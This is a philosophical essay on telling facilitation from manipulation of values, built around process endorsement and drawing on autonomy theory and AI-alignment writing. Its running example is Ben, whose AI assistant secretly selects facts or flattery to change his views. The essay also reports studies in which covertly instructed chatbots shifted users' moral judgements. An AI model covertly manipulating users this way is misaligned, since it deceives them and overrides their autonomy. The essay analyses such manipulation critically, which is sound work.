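# Endorsing the Process of Value Change: A Criterion for Telling Facilitation from Manipulation

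## What is the proposal, and what problem should it solve?

Process endorsement is a person's approval of how their values changed, not of the values they now hold. Writers on personal autonomy and on artificial intelligence have proposed it as a test of influence. Parents, teachers and advertisers, and now recommender systems and chatbots, change what people care about. Some of this influence helps people think, and some manipulates them. The test should distinguish the two without requiring prior agreement on which values are right, because people who disagree about meat or religion still need a shared way to say that an influence was unfair.

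### Three cases

Ana eats meat and has never thought much about it. She joins a discussion group that hears from both a livestock farmer and an animal-rights campaigner, and after a few months of arguing she becomes a vegetarian.

Ben's opinions start and end in the same place as Ana's, but they change through chats with an AI assistant. The assistant secretly picks each message for its predicted effect on him. It sends him a fact about slaughterhouses if that is likely to move him, or flattery if that is more likely to work.

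Cara smokes and wishes she didn't enjoy it. She pays a hypnotist to remove her taste for cigarettes, and the treatment works. (Real hypnosis is probably much weaker than its reputation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, so the case simply supposes a hypnotist who can do it.)

Most people would say that something went wrong with Ben but not with Ana. It is harder to say what. Both are happy with the values they have now, which is called result endorsement. Ben is sincere about this: he thinks eating animals is wrong and is glad he stopped. Their earlier selves don't help us tell the cases apart either, because both would have thought the same thing about turning vegetarian. A test that looks only at where a person started and finished can't distinguish Ana from Ben, so any difference must lie in what happened in between.

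Ben might stop approving of the change if he found out about the assistant. But he could also still think the case against meat is sound and be glad to know it, while being furious about how he came to it. In that case, his anger about the process would be the only difference between him and Ana.

Ben's situation is plausible. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the wrongness of various acts on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person discussed four scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating, and four with a control chatbot that avoided morality. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above the midpoint, and for strictness if they had rated it below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0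 when it argued for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness, and the shifts were still there two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing.

These results call for some caution. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle of a scale when people are asked a second time, and the control scenarios are a weak check on this because their ratings averaged near the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their conclusion that participants were unaware of the influence also rests on indirect evidence, the ratings of liking and convincingness. A person can like a chatbot while knowing that it is trying to influence them.

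This sort of influence can occur without a hidden aim. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), three chatbots withheld recommendations and left participants to decide each dilemma themselves. The participants' average value priorities still shifted temporarily towards personal concerns, and their favourable opinions of the chatbots did not reflect this shift. A user's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the influence was good.

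### Terms

Values are what a person treats as important across many situations. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, place them at the most abstract of four layers, above momentary wants, practical goals and the commitments that make up someone's identity. Ana's view about animals is a value, while any craving she still has for bacon is a want. Much of the literature uses "preferences" for both. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. This definition includes Cara's taste for cigarettes.

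A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, give the example of someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't. Cara likewise wants to lose her taste for smoking. People also have preferences about which causes may alter their preferences, called preference-change preferences. Cara, for instance, is content for a hypnotist to remove her taste for smoking. A change can satisfy someone's meta-preference without satisfying their preference-change preference. Suppose that Cara's well-meaning brother hypnotises her while she is asleep. She now has the tastes she wished for, but she can still object to what he did. Franklin and colleagues make the general point that the way a preference arises matters even when the person is content to have it.

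Coercion changes what people do by force or threat. Honest persuasion offers reasons and evidence and leaves the other person to weigh them. Manipulation is illegitimate influence that is neither of these, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Common examples are guilt trips, nagging, and making someone doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on yours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if manipulation includes all influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and is always wrong, then only rational persuasion is ever legitimate. That would condemn the hypnotist whom Cara hired. Bypassing accounts, the best-known attempt at a narrower definition, define manipulation as influence that goes around a person's capacity to reason.

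Facilitation is influence that helps a person think about their values and meets the proposed criterion for legitimacy. People who study real conversations need a working version of this idea. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots can disempower their users, has rules for deciding whether a conversation distorted someone's values. The rules exempt "genuine moral learning", in which the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values, even if their position has changed. They also exempt conversations that help a user articulate values they already held. The clause about feeling that the view is one's own is result endorsement again, and Ben would satisfy it. Only "reflects" and "thoughtfully", which describe a process, separate him from Ana.

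### The criterion

Let s be the state a person is in before the influence, including their values and beliefs, p the process that changes them, and p(s) the state it leaves them in. E(s, p) is whether the person in state s approves of p. Ana and Ben differ in p, but as far as their values go, they have the same s and the same p(s), so no test that uses only s and p(s) can tell their cases apart.

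The criterion is that an influence on someone's values is legitimate if the person endorses the process when it is truthfully described, and illegitimate if they do not. Not every influence that fails this test is manipulation. A threat at gunpoint fails but is coercion, and a head injury that alters someone's character fails even though nobody brought the change about.

The words "truthfully described" matter because a person's approval can depend on how the process is described. Ben would approve of chatting with an assistant about food, but he may well not approve of an assistant that secretly picks each message for its effect on him, even though both describe the same conversation. An answer to E(s, p) therefore means little unless it is stated with the description of p that the person was given.

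It also matters which state goes into the first place. E(s, p) is before-the-fact endorsement, the approval of the person who has not yet undergone the process. E(p(s), p) is after-the-fact endorsement, the approval of the person whom the process has changed. Hypothetical endorsement is the approval a person would give under specified conditions, such as full information, whether or not they are ever in those conditions. Suppose that Ana and Cara would approve both beforehand and afterwards, and that Ben, told beforehand what the assistant would do, would have refused:

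| | Approves of the new values | E(s, p), before | E(p(s), p), after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | open |
| Cara | yes | yes | yes |

Ben's last entry is open because the assistant may have changed his opinion of such assistants along with his opinion of meat. If so, the process produced its own approval. The table also groups Cara with Ana, although hypnosis involves no more reasoning than Ben's conversations did, and probably less. This reflects the proposal's most distinctive commitment, that people may choose to have their minds changed by means other than argument. What counts as approval is a separate question, and the philosopher John Christman attaches conditions to the reflection behind it.

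Ashton and Franklin reach a similar position from the engineering side. One earlier remedy for manipulative recommender systems penalised "unnatural" shifts in users' preferences, defining natural shifts as those that randomly selected content would cause. Ashton and Franklin object that some users like the way a recommender is changing them. Causal analysis can identify whether a system changed someone and by what route, but judging whether the change was welcome requires knowing the user's preferences about their own preferences. This seems right but incomplete, because the user's attitude to the route also matters, as in the case of the brother who hypnotises Cara in her sleep.

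Kanwal and Tran include a condition similar to after-the-fact endorsement in a mathematical model of people who interact with AI systems. They write θ_t for a person's preferences at time t. The next state depends, with some randomness, on the world, the person's present preferences and beliefs, the AI's action and the design of the interaction. The simpler p(s) leaves out this randomness, though the same discussion group might have left Ana a meat-eater. A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of states and actions. Their condition, reflective endorsement, requires that the person's dissatisfaction with τ, judged by their final preferences θ_T, stay within a set tolerance. This is close to E(p(s), p) but looser, because a trajectory includes the outcome as well as the means, and a person delighted with the outcome may forgive the means. Ben as he is now could easily pass this test. Reflective endorsement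 is only one of several constraints in their scheme, and they also want limits on manipulation.

Versions of the idea are already used to judge real influence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". This applies hypothetical endorsement to a process. For manipulation, the document uses a different test, based on whether the influence works by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Cara's hypnotist would pass a consent test but might fail one about bypassing, so the choice of test could change the verdict.

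### Extrapolating someone's values

The criterion can also be used where nobody has influenced anybody. Someone who wants to act on another person's behalf may need to know what that person would value if they knew more or had thought for longer. Working this out is called extrapolation, and a specified way of doing it is an idealization procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, perhaps with more self-control. It explains that a list is needed because minds can change in any number of ways, only some of which are improvements.

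The best-known proposal of this kind comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that a very powerful AI system should first work out what humanity would want under better conditions, then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision, while giving him box B respects what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would have chosen had he known where the diamond was.

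A harder example shows where process endorsement applies. Fred has decided to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If we extrapolate Fred with his hatred at full strength, he may still want Steve dead, but if we extrapolate him with the hatred reduced, he is horrified at his earlier self. More facts about Steve won't settle which result is Fred's volition, because the answer depends on which parts of Fred the extrapolation includes.

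Yudkowsky's answer is for the AI to ask whether Fred wants a given desire included before it asks what the extrapolated Fred wants. His definition ends by requiring that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which he explains as counting only the desires and aspects of personality that a person would want counted. As he explains it, this clause is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only what goes into the extrapolation. He assigns the power to rewrite or replace the procedure itself to the neighbouring phrase, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", so endorsing a whole idealization procedure requires both clauses.

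The order of the questions matters too. Let q be the idealization procedure and q(s) the imagined, improved Fred. If q(s) were the one to approve q, almost any procedure could pass, as long as the Fred it produced liked it. Yudkowsky rules this out with the made-up word "flongy", whose meaning nobody can settle by consulting a flongier version of themselves. Fred can, however, work out how he would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting wiser Fred the same question, noting at each step how far he has moved from who he was. Each new definition comes from a self the extrapolation has already reached, not from the self that the definition would create.

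The standard idealizing conditions also need people's approval. Franklin and colleagues argue that full information, rational reflection, freedom from pressure and enough time are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. For them, it is not obvious that a calm and fully informed version of themselves has authority, and a procedure that assumes it does favors other people's meta-preferences over theirs.

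Real influence acted on Ben's mind, whereas extrapolating Fred's values leaves his mind untouched but risks letting others act in his name on values he would disown. Fred may also be unable to judge the procedure. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium-distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and long-distance if the present person would find the result incomprehensible. Between ordinary human beings, Yudkowsky would stop at short distance. He would treat Fred's disagreement as final once Fred had heard the argument, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone else's good.

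The same caution applies to Ben. The company behind his assistant might say that a better-informed Ben would have become a vegetarian anyway. That prediction about his values may be right, but it doesn't settle whether the better-informed Ben would have approved of an assistant that secretly chose its messages to make him a vegetarian.

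## What counts as endorsing a process?

So far, endorsing a process has meant approving of it, but approval comes in several kinds. Cara picks a hypnotist and pays him. Ana has no complaint about her discussion group, though she has never thought much about how it works. Nobody asks most people about most of what shapes their values, so we can only guess what they would have said. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about a closely related question: when are a person's desires her own, and when have others put them into her? Their early answers set no condition on the process that produced the desires. They added one because, without it, the desires of people like Ben kept counting as their own.

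### Frankfurt's hierarchy and Dworkin's addition

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay on freedom of the will is the usual starting point. On his account, a desire is a person's own if a higher-order desire, or meta-preference, backs it. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, call this the most influential account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that the backing must be what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, meaning that the person wants the lower desire to be the one that moves her to act.

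Frankfurt's examples are drug addicts. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants a different desire to move him, so when he gives in, his will is not the will he wants. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to let it move him. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, says that both addicts have the desire in the plain sense, but only the willing one has made it his own. Frankfurt's "wanton" has no second-order volitions. Course notes from Pomona College point out that the wanton's will isn't free either, because he has no higher-order wish for it to match.

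Before her treatment, Cara resembles the unwilling addict. Ana and Ben both own their new values on this account, since each cares about animals and each wants that concern to decide what they eat. Frankfurt's test takes a snapshot of how someone's desires fit together, and the two snapshots look alike. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses a purer version of the problem, the case of "psychological twins". Two people have exactly similar minds, but one grew into hers in the ordinary way, while a neurologist implanted the other's against her will. Most people want to say that only the twin who grew up normally is autonomous, and no snapshot can support that. Frankfurt himself, Weimer suggests, was probably willing to treat the twins alike. (Critics also asked what backs the higher-order desire, which is a separate objection.)

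In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Gerald Dworkin argues that an autonomous person must identify with the influences that motivate her, and that this identification must itself meet "certain procedural constraints". He called this second condition procedural independence, meaning that nothing may have influenced the identification in ways that make it alien to the person. The condition does not restrict what she ends up wanting. Some philosophers set a stricter condition and deny that someone who freely chooses to live under another's command is autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this stricter condition risks limiting autonomy to ways of life that the theorist happens to find acceptable.

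Procedural independence is meant for cases like Ben's, but it is hard to apply to him. The assistant influenced his opinion of meat. His wish to live by that opinion may have followed on its own, as Ana's did, in which case nobody tampered with the identification. Calling an influence "alien" doesn't help much, because the word names the fault without specifying which influences have it. *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* connects the fault with conditioning without the victim's knowledge and consent, which applies to Ben but not to Cara. But Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still clearly lack autonomy.

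### Christman's conditions

John Christman moved the test from the desire to its history. Jennings (1996), in *The concept of autonomy*, follows his argument step by step. It begins with a woman who comes back from a religious cult mouthing its creed. She may identify completely with her new beliefs, so Frankfurt's test can't fault them. What bothers people about her, Christman suggests, is how she got those beliefs more than what they are. His article *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) therefore makes a person autonomous relative to a desire on three conditions, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes in full. In paraphrase:

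1. She did not resist the desire's development when attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Resisting a process here means being moved to try to counteract it. Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, explains that attending to a process means having a reasonably full account of the reasoning or causes available to think about. Ana attended to her discussion group for months and kept going back. Cara chose her treatment outright. Ben didn't resist either, but he didn't know what was happening, so his case depends on what he would have done had he known. In the story, he would have refused the assistant, so he fails the condition. This is the first test in the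 series that clearly separates him from Ana. Christman also requires that the person was in a position to reflect on the process. Ben fails this requirement regardless of what he would have done, because the assistant's secrecy kept him from reflecting.

A possible objection is that people often disapprove in advance of desires they later welcome. Someone might hate the idea of falling in love with a particular colleague and then be very happy about it. Christman (1991) distinguishes endorsing a process from endorsing its result, and answers that her autonomy depends on her attitude to how she came to be in love, not on whom she loves. His conditions are less clear about when she must have this attitude. They consider whether a person resists a desire while it is developing, when she is somewhere between s and p(s), so her attitude is neither before-the-fact nor after-the-fact endorsement.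 For childhood, however, he asks what the adult thinks, looking back, of how her parents and teachers formed her.

The condition about self-reflection concerns factors, such as drugs and emotional stress, that cloud a person's ability to reflect. Cara fails it if it is read strictly, because someone under hypnosis is in no state to reflect or resist. Christman makes an exception for people who choose, with a clear head, to expose themselves to such factors. Jennings reports that one of Christman's examples is hypnosis to give up smoking. The exception doesn't cover Cara's brother, who hypnotised her while she slept. It rests on a general argument from *Autonomy and Personal History* that, for any process that seems to destroy autonomy, one can imagine a person who, in strange enough circumstances, would autonomously want her choices formed that way. Forbidding that process outright would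 override the self-government that the theory is meant to protect.

The same condition excludes very little in Ben's case, because flattery seldom stops anyone from reflecting. Suppose he had grown so fond of the assistant that he would have carried on without objecting even after learning its method. He would then meet the non-resistance condition, and it's doubtful that fondness clouds reflection in a way that would disqualify his response.

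Minimal rationality is also easy to meet. The beliefs and desires involved can't be manifestly inconsistent, but the beliefs don't have to be true or well supported. Christman deliberately asks for no more than this. Evidence comes in degrees, so requiring good evidence would leave no clear line between free and unfree choices. Requiring correct values would be worse, because it would let a ruler bully people in the name of their more rational selves, a danger Isaiah Berlin had described. Ana meets the condition unless a glaring contradiction lies behind her change of mind. Ben meets it too, and would even if the assistant had told him consistent lies about slaughterhouses. Cara meets it unless she has deceived herself, for instance by deciding that she wants the treatment when she only wants her family to stop nagging.

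Ana and Cara pass and Ben fails, as most people would want. But apart from the point about secrecy, Ben fails only because of one counterfactual, which a modest change in his feelings about the assistant would reverse. In a reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman concedes that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", since any number of accidental factors could affect the imagined situation. Whether Ben would have accepted the assistant might have depended on his mood that day.

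### Mele's objections

Alfred Mele criticizes the three conditions for what they leave out. One criticism concerns conflict between desires. Christman's example was a sprinter who can't help lunging forward when the starting gun goes off. He thinks she still acts freely as long as the urge doesn't overpower a desire to stop. Mele imagines that a spectator's shout gives her a fleeting wish not to run. Because of past pranks, she has already decided, on reflection, to ignore such shouts, and she runs. She now has conflicting desires, but it's hard to see how her autonomy has suffered. Ana's occasional craving for bacon seems harmless for the same reason.

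Mele also notices that the rationality condition applies only to a person's reflection on how the desire developed, and doesn't require her to be rational now. Christman accepted the point in correspondence and said he wanted to require present rationality as well.

The third criticism has done the most damage to the 1991 theory. Weimer retells Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who decides, after careful reflection, to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. Once addicted, she concludes that the experiment is more dangerous than she had realised and that she should get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but she can't, even though she developed it autonomously. Mele therefore distinguishes a person's autonomy in developing a desire from her autonomy in continuing to have it, and both from her autonomy over its influence on her behaviour. He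 proposes that someone who cannot get rid of a desire has it autonomously only if she does not rationally judge it best to get rid of it.

This seems right about Alice, but it matters less for a criterion of legitimate influence. Alice has lost control of part of her mind, but nobody manipulated her. The same could happen to Cara. If her treatment left her with a permanent disgust at cigarette smoke that she later wanted to lose, she would lack control over it, but the hypnotist would have done nothing illegitimate as long as he had told her that it might be permanent. If he hadn't told her, she would have approved a safer-sounding treatment than the one she received.

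### From non-resistance to non-alienation

Christman himself raises another difficulty in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, where he says he might love being able to play the piano but hate the techniques his crotchety old teacher used on him. A pupil who would have resisted the lessons fails the non-resistance condition, yet it would be odd to conclude that her playing is not her own.

Christman's later theory, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, avoids this result by asking whether the person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on it in light of how it came about. She is alienated if she feels that the trait constricts her like an outside force and wants to reject it and resist its effects; mild regret is not enough. His example is a revolutionary who had suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured, and who discovers that she remains devoted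 to the cause only because of what was done to her. If the discovery would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in question. This doubt does not arise for someone who thinks her upbringing was too strict but accepts how she turned out.

The new condition is meant to improve on Frankfurt's idea of identifying with a desire, which could mean two things. Identifying with a trait could mean merely admitting that one has it, which is too weak because even an addict can admit his addiction. It could also mean embracing the trait wholeheartedly, which is too demanding because hardly anyone feels that way about every part of a normal, conflicted personality. Christman wants a standard in between that lets a person accept her own tensions ironically. He also thinks the capacity to reflect is not enough, since a person might never use it and keep acting from traits she would reject if she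 did.

If Ben is furious about the assistant but keeps his view of meat, then on the later theory he is not alienated from his vegetarianism, so it is his own. That is sensible, and nobody should tell him to go back to eating meat. But the later theory can't be used to judge the assistant, because its conditions concern Ben's attitude to the result once he knows about the process, while the 1991 conditions concern his attitude to the process itself. Similarly, the piano pupil can keep playing even though her teacher's methods may have been cruel. A criterion for judging influence has to concern the person's attitude to the process, whichever theory better explains when values are a person's own.

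In *Autonomous by default*, Michael Quante (2012) objects to the change on other grounds. He argues that Christman rejects wholehearted endorsement as too demanding and then jumps to the opposite extreme. If only deep alienation destroys autonomy, then almost anyone short of a psychological breakdown is autonomous, but if milder alienation destroys it too, the new condition is about as demanding as the old one. Most real attitudes lie between these extremes. Quante sorts attitudes into plain and wholehearted endorsement, plain and deep rejection, and two kinds of neutrality: finding a trait unimportant, and not yet having made up one's mind. He adds that criticising one's own traits is itself an exercise of autonomy, so a negative judgement alone can't show that autonomy is missing.

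His last point works less well for processes. Ben's anger at the assistant shows that he can judge for himself, but he is judging something another party did to him, and his judgement counts against the process. But the missing middle is as much a problem for process endorsement as for Christman. Ana might think the campaigner in her discussion group was a bit of a bully. It would be strange to call the group's influence illegitimate for that reason, so the criterion has to allow for her reservation.

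### Three strengths of endorsement

In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister lists several things philosophers have meant by endorsing a motive: having a higher-order desire for it, taking it to be a reason, or not being alienated from it. She argues that none of these works for every kind of person, and that philosophers should distinguish two forms of endorsement. For processes, the useful distinction is among active approval, absence of objection, and the approval a person would give if asked.

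Active approval means that the person has considered the process and favours it, as Cara does with hypnosis. If all legitimate influence needed active approval, very little would be legitimate, since hardly anyone has considered and approved the way their friends talk to them. Even Ana might not meet this standard.

Absence of objection means she has considered the process and does not object. It is close to Christman's non-resistance, and it leaves room for Ana's reservation about the campaigner, because a person can dislike part of a process without objecting to the whole. It also includes both of Quante's kinds of neutrality, which makes it a little too permissive. Someone who says the seating plan at the discussion group doesn't matter has reached a judgment, but someone who says she can't yet tell whether the discussion was fair has not, so her lack of objection shouldn't count for much.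 Ben's silence during his chats counts for nothing, because he didn't know there was anything to object to.

Hypothetical endorsement is the approval a person would give if asked. The other two kinds describe an attitude that someone has, while this one describes an attitude that she may never form, and the imagined answer could be enthusiastic or merely tolerant. It is also the easiest to abuse, since the influencer can supply the answer on her behalf. Quante raises a difficulty about whose standards the imagined reflection should use. Relying on the person's own psychology repeats her blind spots, but if the reflection uses general assumptions about what people find acceptable, the verdict may have little to do with her.

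The strength of endorsement required should depend on the case. Ana could have argued with the group or stopped going, so her not objecting is good evidence that she accepted its influence. Cara can't object while she is hypnotized, so she has to actively approve beforehand, as Christman's exception requires. Hidden influence like Ben's causes the most worry, but the person has no attitude to the real process until someone reveals it. Until then, the only evidence available is hypothetical endorsement, which is the weakest kind.

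Quante would replace lists of conditions with what he calls a default-and-challenge model, in which people count as autonomous until someone gives a good reason for doubt. The model works well for open processes of influence, and it spares people from reviewing every conversation they have. It works much less well for the assistant, because the people best placed to challenge it don't know it is there.

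### How finely to describe a process

All of these attitudes depend on how the process is described. Ben, for example, approves of his chats when they are described as "a conversation about food" but rejects them when they are described as "messages chosen to move me". Let d be a description of the process p, and let E(s, p, d) be whether someone in state s approves of p as d describes it. A person can only answer E(s, p, d), not whether they approve of p under no description at all. Without a rule for choosing d, anyone who wants a particular verdict can get it by choosing the wording.

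One possible rule is to use the description of the process that the person had at the time. This respects her point of view, but any influence that is hidden well enough would pass. The opposite rule is to use a complete description. For Ana's change of mind, that would include every nerve impulse and every cup of coffee. She could not take it all in, and she would learn little from the parts she could.

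Christman proposes something in between. While discussing desires that arise without any change of belief, such as the desire to sleep, he allows any level of description that the person can consider and that is not "patently inconsistent" with a verifiably true description at a deeper level. This rules out telling Ben that the assistant is a neutral information service. It allows "a conversation about food", which is consistent with the deeper facts but omits them. Ben can therefore approve of the chats under one permitted description and disapprove of the same chats under another. Christman could reply that the person must also understand the process, or that the description must be "relevantly full", as he says elsewhere. His 2009 conditions, which Quante reproduces, call for a history "adequately described". These requirements help, but they leave open what makes a description full or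 adequate enough.

Another candidate is to describe the process as the influencer saw it, including the reason for each step. Ben's assistant sent the slaughterhouse fact because it was likely to move him, so Ben should hear that. This works very well for deliberate manipulation, but not when nobody intended the change, as with the chatbots that shifted people's priorities while withholding recommendations. The resulting description is also too favorable to sincere influencers who misunderstand themselves. The campaigner in Ana's group, for example, may believe that he only presents facts.

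A better rule looks at whether further detail would change the answer. Call d fine enough for a person if no true addition to it would change her verdict:

E(s, p, d) = E(s, p, d′) for every true description d′ that adds detail to d.

"A conversation about food" leaves out too much, because Ben endorses the process under that description but not once he learns how the assistant picked its messages. "Messages chosen to move me" may also be incomplete. If Ben learned that his doctor had set up the assistant to protect his heart, he might relent, and if he then learned that a tofu company was paying the doctor, he might object again. The rule is to keep adding details until his answer stops changing. The description can leave out nerve impulses, since they would make no difference to him.

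Nobody can check every fact that might be added to a description, so in practice a description is detailed enough only until someone produces a fact that changes the answer. That is tolerable, and because anyone who knows the fact can raise it, not only Ben, Quante's model is more useful here than it was for hidden influence as a whole. More awkwardly, some facts change people's answers for silly reasons. Ana might have stayed away from the discussion group had she known that its organiser supports a rival football club. Minimal rationality doesn't exclude this, since her grudge isn't inconsistent. If her objection counts, it makes a fair discussion illegitimate. If it doesn't, someone other than Ana has to decide which facts are relevant, and the criterion no longer rests on her approval alone. Some outside judgement of relevance is probably unavoidable, which makes the proposal less neutral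 than it first appears.

The description must also say something about where the process leads without making the question about the result. If Ben hears that the assistant will make him a vegetarian, he may refuse just because he likes meat. If he hears nothing about a destination, he won't know that someone has already chosen one. A reasonable compromise is to tell him that the assistant is steering him towards a particular view, but not which one. Another check is to ask whether he would be happy for the assistant to secretly steer his neighbours towards his own opinions. If so, he may be objecting to vegetarianism more than to secret steering, though this isn't quite conclusive, because people often care less about what happens to their neighbours. Unlike the destination, permanence affects whether a person can change her mind later, so Cara needs to know about it whatever the treatment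 does to her tastes.

Wording can change a person's answer even when two descriptions contain the same facts. Ben may answer differently when asked about "messages tailored to you" than about "messages picked to work on you." Adding detail won't fix this, so his answer should also stay the same when the phrasing changes. If it doesn't, he has no settled attitude for the criterion to use.

Secrecy is a last complication, because an accurate description of Ben's assistant includes the fact that he doesn't know what it is doing. Once he hears this about a particular chat, that chat can no longer go ahead as described. He could agree in general terms to some secret influence at an unpredictable time, as people agree to let their friends surprise them. Without an agreement like that, he can give a fully informed answer about the actual process only once it is over, when it may already have changed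 what he thinks of such assistants.

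## Can a process produce its own approval?

Suppose that Ben learns about the assistant and doesn't mind. He says that people resist good arguments, that a little flattery gets them past the resistance, and that he is grateful somebody took the trouble. A year earlier he would have found this view horrible. If endorsing an influence afterward is enough to make it legitimate, the assistant did nothing wrong, partly because it changed him so thoroughly.

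The circularity objection is that a process could produce the very approval that makes it legitimate. On the simple version of the criterion, a process p is legitimate whenever the person it has changed approves of it, so only E(p(s), p) matters. Suppose we take a process that would leave anyone outraged and add a last step that makes the person approve of everything that has just happened to her, including that step. If we call the longer process p*, the last step guarantees that E(p*(s), p*) is a yes. A manipulator could therefore get a version of any process to pass, however bad, by manipulating the person once more.

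A truthful description of a process does not stop the process from producing its own approval. Adding true details until the answer stops changing works for Ben as he was before the process. But the last step of p* can make the person approve of p* whatever true details she is given, so that E(p*(s), p*, d) is yes for every true description d. She would look like an ideal judge, fully informed and settled in her opinion.

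Real manipulators can rarely install a step like that, but they may not need one. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after going through some idealization procedure. The view needs a way to pick the procedure, and one option is to let the idealized person pick it. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. Some procedures would at least be consistent, since anyone who went through them would choose them. But Carlsmith concludes that this kind of self-ratification is too easy to achieve, because far too many procedures have it. Someone who comes out of a procedure with new values will judge, by those values, that it led her to what matters, so she has good reason to think well of it. Even someone brainwashed into caring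 only about making paperclips could easily regard the brainwashing as "seeing the light".

In this argument, endorsing the result leads a person to endorse the process, even if no one planned it. To approve of her brainwashing, the paperclip enthusiast only has to care about paperclips and notice that she would have made fewer without it. The more deeply a process changes what someone cares about, the more likely they are to approve of it this way. This is a problem because a deep change is a reason to examine the process more closely.

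Carlsmith objects that self-ratification leaves a person's true values wildly indeterminate and loses touch with what she cares about now. Only the second objection applies unchanged when self-ratification is used as a criterion for judging influence. The criterion would give definite answers, but nearly all influence would count as legitimate.

Self-ratification isn't a sign of wrongdoing either. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and direct logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too might now call it brainwashing, but after reading it she would call it a window onto a more compelling way to live. Carlsmith doesn't say which judgment is right. Novels are an ordinary way for people to come to care about new things, so it would be rash to dismiss her later opinion just because it came from the book. Ana's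 discussion group may also have ratified itself, if months of arguing taught her to think highly of argument.

### Beth and the dean

Alfred Mele's case of Beth, which Gorin retells in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), makes the objection harder to avoid. Beth is an academic whose dean wishes she were more industrious. The dean hires psychologists, who find out what motivates her. They then use brainwashing to instil the mental states of a highly motivated and productive scholar and erase the values that had been holding her back.

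Suppose Beth later finds the psychologists' invoices. She now cares about her research more than almost anything else. She can see that the old Beth, with her long lunches and half-finished book, would never have changed by herself, so she thanks the dean.

Beth's approval is harder to dismiss than the paperclip enthusiast's because her values are not absurd. Many academics share them, and universities reward them. She isn't confused or misinformed, and she reasons well from values that somebody else put there. Like the psychological twin whose mind a neurologist altered, she would pass any test of her present state alone. Most people would still say that the dean wronged her.

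Cara also thanks her hypnotist, and he too changed her directly, without giving her reasons. But she hired him, whereas the dean can point only to the approval Beth gave after his psychologists changed her. Gorin offers a different diagnosis, that the brainwashing entirely bypasses Beth's rational capacities.

### Consent after the fact

Philosophers have argued for decades about retrospective approval in connection with paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that "future-oriented consent" limits what parents may do. On this view, a parent who restricts a child is wagering that the child will later see the wisdom of it. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea to paternalism in general. She based a complex condition on actual consent and took it to be necessary and sufficient for justifying paternalism. In the part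 of the condition quoted in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979), the person may consent before or after the interference, and it can be enough that she is disposed to consent if asked or given relevant information.

The idea is most convincing in John Stuart Mill's example of an officer who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, has no time to warn him, and grabs him. Once the man hears about the bridge, he is likely to approve. His approval counts as evidence because the officer moved him without changing his values, so he can judge the officer by the same values he had before. Beth can't do this, because the psychologists changed the values she uses to judge them. The less a process changes what a person uses to judge it, the better evidence their later approval is.

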